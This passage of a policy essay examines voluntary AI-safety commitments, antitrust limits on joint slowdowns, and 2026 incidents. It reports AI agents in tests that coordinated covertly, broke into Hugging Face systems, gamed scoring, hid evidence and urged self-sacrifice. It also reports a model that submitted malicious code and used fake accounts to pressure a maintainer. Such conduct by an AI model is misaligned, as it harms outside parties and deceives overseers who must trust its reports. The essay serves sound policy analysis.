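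Promises that outsiders can't easily check will score low on a rubric that relies on public evidence, whether or not companies kept them, so low scores don't show that companies neglected those promises. A company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to publish the details, which would help thieves. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. Because the study scored only companies that had signed, it can't show whether signing changed what they did.

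### Seoul and the spread of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They included Mistral from France and Zhipu from China as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of risk. It also had to name thresholds beyond which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

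This was the strictest joint promise AI developers had made, but each company chose its own thresholds, much as the members of Responsible Care set their own pollution targets. By late 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with a published framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the original 16 signatories were on the list, while IBM, Mistral and Samsung were among those missing. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time for Paris and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed that deadline, and xAI published the final version in August.

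A list of published frameworks does not show whether they are any good. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in AI training, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on dozens of indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and Zhipu received a D, the same grade as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not signed at Seoul. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people.

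The grades measure companies against what the panel thinks they ought to do, which is more than most of them promised. They still allow a crude test of whether signing helped, because they include a company outside the agreement. Three signatories did no better than that company, but the grades cover far too few companies to settle the question.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI and judged that frontier developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Rost divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices has all three, since companies must report faults, advisory committees question them, and the regulator can order a recall. The AI pledges let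 outsiders observe some of what developers do, but they give no body the power to impose consequences. Rost was the only rater, though, and acknowledges that the sample can't show whether the strain on accountability comes from weak institutions or from the difficulty of overseeing very capable AI.

Later joint commitments were less demanding. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers committed to publishing statistics on how people use AI and to testing their models in more languages, according to Mint's *AI Summit* (2026). A company loses little by doing either, and better performance in Hindi or Swahili brings in customers. If the companies keep these commitments, we will learn little about whether voluntary coordination can survive when the parties gain by defecting.

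### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic has ditched its core AI safety promise* quotes the clause that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

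Anthropic had already loosened some details by then. Its online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four points on which it fell short in the first year, including finishing one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it also narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard.

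On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, and a board member compared the rule to the company tying itself to the mast. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

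Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, 8 July version) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

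Anthropic therefore divided its earlier promises into two groups. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company will keep some protections whatever its competitors do, such as filters and access controls on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Other measures, including some that it had promised to take alone, became recommendations for the whole industry. A table in an appendix sets out when Anthropic will hold back because of what its rivals are doing. The table's first two rows concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose use in research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

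| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which it could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
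| A competitor is about level with it and takes few precautions | No specific promise |

The appendix omits the last row because Anthropic made no commitment for that situation, although it wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. That situation, a close race with a careless rival, is the most dangerous one in the Armstrong model. The second promise also depends on every competitor meeting the standard. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, all four would do so about 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they all did, and rivals do not usually show one another their safety work.

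A company in a prisoners' dilemma would gain by racing when everyone else was careful, so it would have no reason to mean the promise in the second row. If the company does mean it, the appendix describes a game of trust. But a company that expected the condition never to be met could make the same promise without giving anything up. And if two companies both adopted the clause, each could wait for evidence about the other instead of moving first.

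Anthropic also goes beyond the usual dilemma by arguing that restraint by one careful developer could make everyone less safe. Outsiders have no good way to test this claim, and it is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models. It could still be correct, particularly if rivals used the time to catch up and spent less on safety.

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to the version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dated 15 April. When it introduced that version, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

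Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause's conditions make it narrower than the critics might suggest, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

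Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contained a similar idea. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only one company used them, and warned that DeepMind's own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company has since revised the document twice, and the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version improves on its predecessor by adding a stronger security standard, but its section on governance is thin and it relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

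At Seoul, these companies had promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. That promise had no exception for competition, so it is hard to reconcile with clauses that excuse a company when its rivals are careless. A company could reply that it has only moved its thresholds, as the Seoul text allowed.

### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

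The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, says the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Mowshowitz also credits the original policy with leading Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

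A company that expects to miss a requirement can rewrite it first, so a count of breaches would be low. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to represent the public interest. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give outsiders advance notice.

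The policy has some independent checks. The trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approves the reviewers, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the models are safe.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It built an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders offered rewards for doing the same. The work is valuable if it succeeded as described, but it has a weakness as evidence about compliance, because an organisation that chooses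 its own goals can be expected to choose ones it can meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified the same weakness in treaties.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. As the National Law Review describes it, the accord sets out four layers of control:

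1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls, the monitoring and the methods of detection.
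4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports and makes sure that problems are corrected.

Each layer checks the one before it, so managers are not the only judges of their own controls. But the accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board must do about a serious problem. The company can choose and pay its auditor and does not have to publish the results. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, whereas the Seoul commitments at least required each company to choose one.

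Audits of Responsible Care had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents, which is a discouraging precedent. An AI auditor's confirmation that a company has "robust" controls might have as little effect. The nuclear industry's safety body could turn to a government regulator, but the accord names no agency to receive a bad report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), he also praised the companies' "self-policing" and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can punish companies for deceiving consumers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, suggests that the FTC might use that power against a company that breaks its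 public promise, which would make the accord a little more enforceable than it looks.

Cato also warns that, because the sanctions are undefined, officials could punish a company with fines or tools such as export controls without having to meet a clear standard. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may therefore have reason to keep the accord, but it may be just as careful not to offend the administration on matters unrelated to safety. The accord also does not cover new developers that did not sign, and they could gain customers by skipping the audits.

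The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to the National Law Review, the accord could become a model for legislation that would require companies to have controls and independent tests but leave the technical details to experts. The European accord on car fronts served as a model for legislation when a directive adopted its crash tests. But the signatories' statement is a weak threat. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so a company that signed in September had little reason to expect that a breach would soon lead to a federal law.

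On 3 December the companies and the administration set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) describes the deadlines as binding, but some of the White House statement's wording is weaker. For example, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Nobody has explained what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

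The dates at least make failure easier to see. An outsider can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, but can't say when a company has clearly failed to put "robust" controls in place. It will be much harder to learn whether the auditor finds anything, since the reports can remain private.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Two months after the accord, companies backed an even softer text, a set of ten principles launched at a reception that King Charles III hosted at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. The King had met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions between American and European leaders, guided the drafting. AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that representatives of companies, government and universities worked out the text in confidential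 discussions. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the launch.

Reports differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed, and that the text includes no enforcement or duty to report. The difference matters little in practice, since IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) confirms that the aim was not "to prescribe a regulatory system".

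Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people should always control it. Decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care should remain human decisions. Developers and the organisations that use their systems should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to the text quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles also call for internationally agreed limits on AI that replicates itself or helps to make biological weapons.

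Almost any developer could claim to follow most of this. According to Fearon's model, parties make vague promises when they do not expect anyone to detect cheating. According to Schäfer's history of soft law, they do so when they disagree. There is some evidence for the second explanation here. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended the September meeting and argued that safe deployment is each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. The King referred to "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". A company that wants a slower pace and a chip maker that does not can both endorse a principle such as fairness.

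### Delays that no law required

Some developers have paused work or withheld models without a law requiring it. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed its other development, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

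OpenAI applied its own standard and gave up about a month of sales from a new model in a very competitive market, which is a counterexample to the idea that companies never hold back unless a law makes them. But it had self-interested reasons to do so. Customers do not want software that deceives them, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over the July incident, so another incident could have been expensive. Responsible Care similarly succeeded in reducing accidents, which also cost the companies themselves money.

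In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the second of two essays arguing for pacing and legislation, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes AI more capable.

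The six-week delay probably has a tiny effect on the race as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

The 14-day wait is likely to have a small effect for a similar reason. Suppose a new model would make Anthropic's researchers 10% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model they would do as much as in 12.7 days with the new one, so they would lose a little over one day by waiting. The loss grows if each new model speeds up research much more than the last, which is what worries Amodei.

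A short delay by one company can still be useful if it helps the company find a fault in its model. It can also show rivals that a developer is willing to give something up, which matters when cooperation depends on trust. It is unclear how much the threat of regulation contributed to the delay. Firms sometimes make voluntary cuts to fend off a law, but Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked for a law.

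Anthropic's other recent promise shows how a company can keep a voluntary commitment only in part. In September 2026 the company promised to give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access to its systems that an employee has, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment, but he wrote after Amodei's second essay that neither company was providing all the access it had promised. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets, and protecting them while letting outsiders in takes money and effort. The companies are still admitting evaluators, so outsiders can learn more than before.

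### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

If one company's six-week delay gains only two or three days, a delay by all of them would presumably gain more, but American competition law may forbid them to agree on one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal per se, regardless of their benefits.

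Agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output belong to the second group. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because the companies would be promising to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. If restricting output was the agreement's sole purpose, the firm thinks a safety argument would be unlikely to make it lawful.

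The Supreme Court has rejected arguments of this kind before. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more, although better pay might well have improved the clients' defence.

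Breaking the Sherman Act can be a crime, and private parties who sue can recover three times their losses. This changes the payoffs in the earlier game, where each company gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. Suppose the companies could reach mutual restraint only by agreeing on it, and there was a 50% chance that a court would then make each of them pay 5. The agreement would be worth 0.5 to each company on average, so both would prefer to race.

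The legal risk of an agreement depends heavily on its form. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer in court, but it leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. The accord's plan for regular meetings to develop safety standards is closer to the second. Companies can also make conditional promises separately, as Anthropic did. Courts do not generally treat parallel decisions as an agreement, though openly inviting rivals to hold back production can attract the authorities' attention.

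Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September 2026, proposed three steps, and the law affects them differently. The first, placing evaluators inside companies, needs no agreement between competitors. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified tests before its developer continued. Developers might also agree to limit the computing power used for training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. The third step, an agreement that included non-democratic governments, would also need international inspections.

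Existing law offers partial protection from antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to certain joint research projects, and companies that register a project face only single damages instead of triple. Holland & Knight considers this protection incomplete for agreements to pace AI development. The firm adds that companies would have to protect their trade secrets and consider directors' duties to shareholders, who might object to a deal that gives up profits.

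Informal support from the White House would not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down together. In 1940, the Supreme Court heard the case of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices. The companies argued that government officials had known of the scheme and approved it, but the Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. The Defense Production Act of 1950 does let the president sponsor certain agreements between competitors for national defence, with protection from antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate to get more goods to hospitals during the pandemic, but it is unclear whether the act could cover an agreement to slow down. If it does not, developers who wanted a joint slowdown would have to ask Congress for permission.

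## The incidents of 2026 and the calls for binding rules

In July 2026 AI models attacked people and organisations unconnected to the tests the models were taking. By the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing limits on their own industry, and Anthropic's chief executive wanted Congress to impose them. The hypothesis predicts this order of events, but it explains the events only if the incidents were failures of voluntary coordination and led to the demands for a law.

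### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own.) OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

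Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

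OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. Some of the story would have come out whatever OpenAI did, because Hugging Face had announced an intrusion by an AI agent the week before. OpenAI acknowledged that announcement in a statement that appears in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

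OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI staff had accidentally given the agents tasks they could not solve, and many agents looked for ways to cheat the scoring system. They hid the evidence, and some urged others to sacrifice themselves to gain information for the group.

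OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days, and could examine only one week of the two-month episode. They used AI to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, but METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called these AI readers "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers, which the inquiry left out, was probably more important than the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and its own report covered the whole two months in less depth.

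### The British test

The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that the institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

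In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) found no resulting real-world harm but still treated the incident as serious.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions, so this was not an escape. But nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

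### Broken promises or bad engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thought people were wrong to describe the Hugging Face break-in as AI going rogue. In Khlaaf's view, the agents were carrying out a task that OpenAI had given them, with a faulty reward, and few people understand the limits of the software that seals off a test environment. If so, the incident resulted from one company's engineering mistakes and has little to do with voluntary coordination.

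The problem was wider than one company. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments, faked results or hidden what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models.

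A problem that all the developers share could still be technical, since they train their models in similar ways. Competition may make it worse, because a company that spends an extra month securing its test environment loses a month to its rivals. But AISI has no rivals and sells no product, and its test also went wrong, which suggests that some such incidents would happen even without a race.

It is also hard to find a promise that OpenAI clearly broke. The White House commitments of 2023 concerned tests before release and the protection of model weights. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* summarises a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the companies' safety frameworks had mostly addressed the risks of deploying finished models. The break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model. The Seoul commitments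 did cover development, but they let each company choose its own limits.

OpenAI had apparently promised too little. In August it admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This fits the second step of the hypothesis, because companies under competitive pressure have a reason to keep their promises narrow. But the same thing would have happened if nobody had foreseen the danger when the companies wrote their frameworks.

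A better example of voluntary coordination giving way came in September, in a case where nobody was hurt. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without sending it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had helped make outside testing a custom, but it was free to drop the custom because no law required it.

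Reporting is voluntary too. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies do not have to report such events. This weakens the evidence on the third step, visibility, because the public will mostly hear about failures with an outside victim if companies can keep quiet about the rest.

### From the employees' statement to Amodei's first essay

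On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The situation they described is a prisoners' dilemma, or something close to it.

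The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development deliberately, in case the world needed them, but they did not ask for a law. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much they disagreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a deliberate slowdown might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought it was better to have a plan than to panic.

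The signatories may have drafted the statement before the news of the break-in, since a statement with that many signatures takes time to organise and they were mainly worried about the automation of research. OpenAI gave a noncommittal reply. It wrote in a post, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to slow it down.

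By September OpenAI's position had hardened. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, said voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to pass binding requirements before it adjourned in December. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, the company wanted common testing standards, independent assessment of the most advanced models, stricter cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI conceded that it had previously declined to endorse some of these measures. It also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which it had lobbied against.

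Public alarm had grown shortly before, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. In a widely shared post, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build AI that improves itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It had done little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it a mistake to treat the break-in as one company's failure and urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them.

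The last of his three steps, after evaluators inside companies and coordination between developers in democratic countries, was an agreement that included countries such as China. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* sets out the kinds of international agreement he had in mind, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
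- tests of every model before release, perhaps under a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause

Amodei compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. At that point he saw law and voluntary action as parallel routes. Passing laws takes time, he wrote, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

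His rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed, promised to let evaluators into OpenAI and said pacing meant progress that was still rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be" because of safety checks. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Agreement in principle was little evidence that a company would slow down, since even a company that gains by defecting in a prisoners' dilemma wants everybody to slow down. Altman's promise about evaluators was worth more because outsiders could check whether he kept it.

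### Five principles and a ceiling

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei moved from parallel routes to law, arguing that only a law could make all the companies comply. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord but said that one company going back on its promises is enough to put the public in danger. If each of the six companies that signed the accord has a 95% chance of keeping its word for a year, the chance that all six do so is about 74%. This argument would hold even if most companies had no wish to defect, so it does not depend on a prisoners' dilemma. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

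He proposed five principles for a federal law, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would report serious incidents to the public.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and threats to national security. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.
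3. Embedded evaluators. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, apart from some safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing. The law would either cap the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level without matching safety measures. Amodei prefers the second method, with an agency setting the levels.

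Earlier promises had not clearly covered the test that led to the break-in, but the first principle would have. A 90-day wait under the fourth principle would set researchers back about 8 days if a new model made them 10% faster, and 45 days if it made them twice as fast. Amodei compared the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

He wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they followed the law. Zvi supports all this but doubts it would work against a company that wanted to evade it. Somebody has to decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough, and a careless company could write a report that met the formal requirements.

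In the same essay, Amodei still defends voluntary action, through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices made them choose it, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This enforcement by the labour market could work for practices that recruits notice and care about, but recruits are unlikely to know how well a company seals off its test environments. Zvi objects that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence, also induces other companies to race, although it could influence their safety practices from second place.

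A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit the gap in capability between people and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people. Before moving up to each tier of capability, a company would have to show that it had protected against the dangers of that tier. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. The limit could rise as safety methods improved.

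OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Developers calculate the score differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged, so their figures are hard to compare and a shared limit is difficult to enforce.

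Both companies believe that a cautious developer will lose out to careless ones unless everybody follows the same rules. They differ on enforcement. UA.News notes that Amodei proposed agencies, licences and the power to block a model, while Altman and Brockman did not explain what role government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had asked for binding requirements in September, so the omission probably doesn't reflect a change of mind. But the company had also written that month that it would build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support".

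### The race with China

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown soon after the September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His argument has some merit, because an American law binds only companies that operate in the United States. If advanced AI determines which country has the strongest army and economy, a country that gives up its lead may never get it back, even if it later repeals the law that slowed it down.

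He went further in other posts. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him calling the fear that AI will take over the world a "Hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Truthout also describes public support for regulating AI as overwhelming. That support matters to legislators, but it doesn't show how many people would accept slower medical progress or a smaller lead over China in exchange for more safety.

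In the September essay Amodei had already argued that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He also wants to preserve the American lead by stopping exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access from there to data centres, and protecting model weights better against theft. That lead would give American companies time to be careful.

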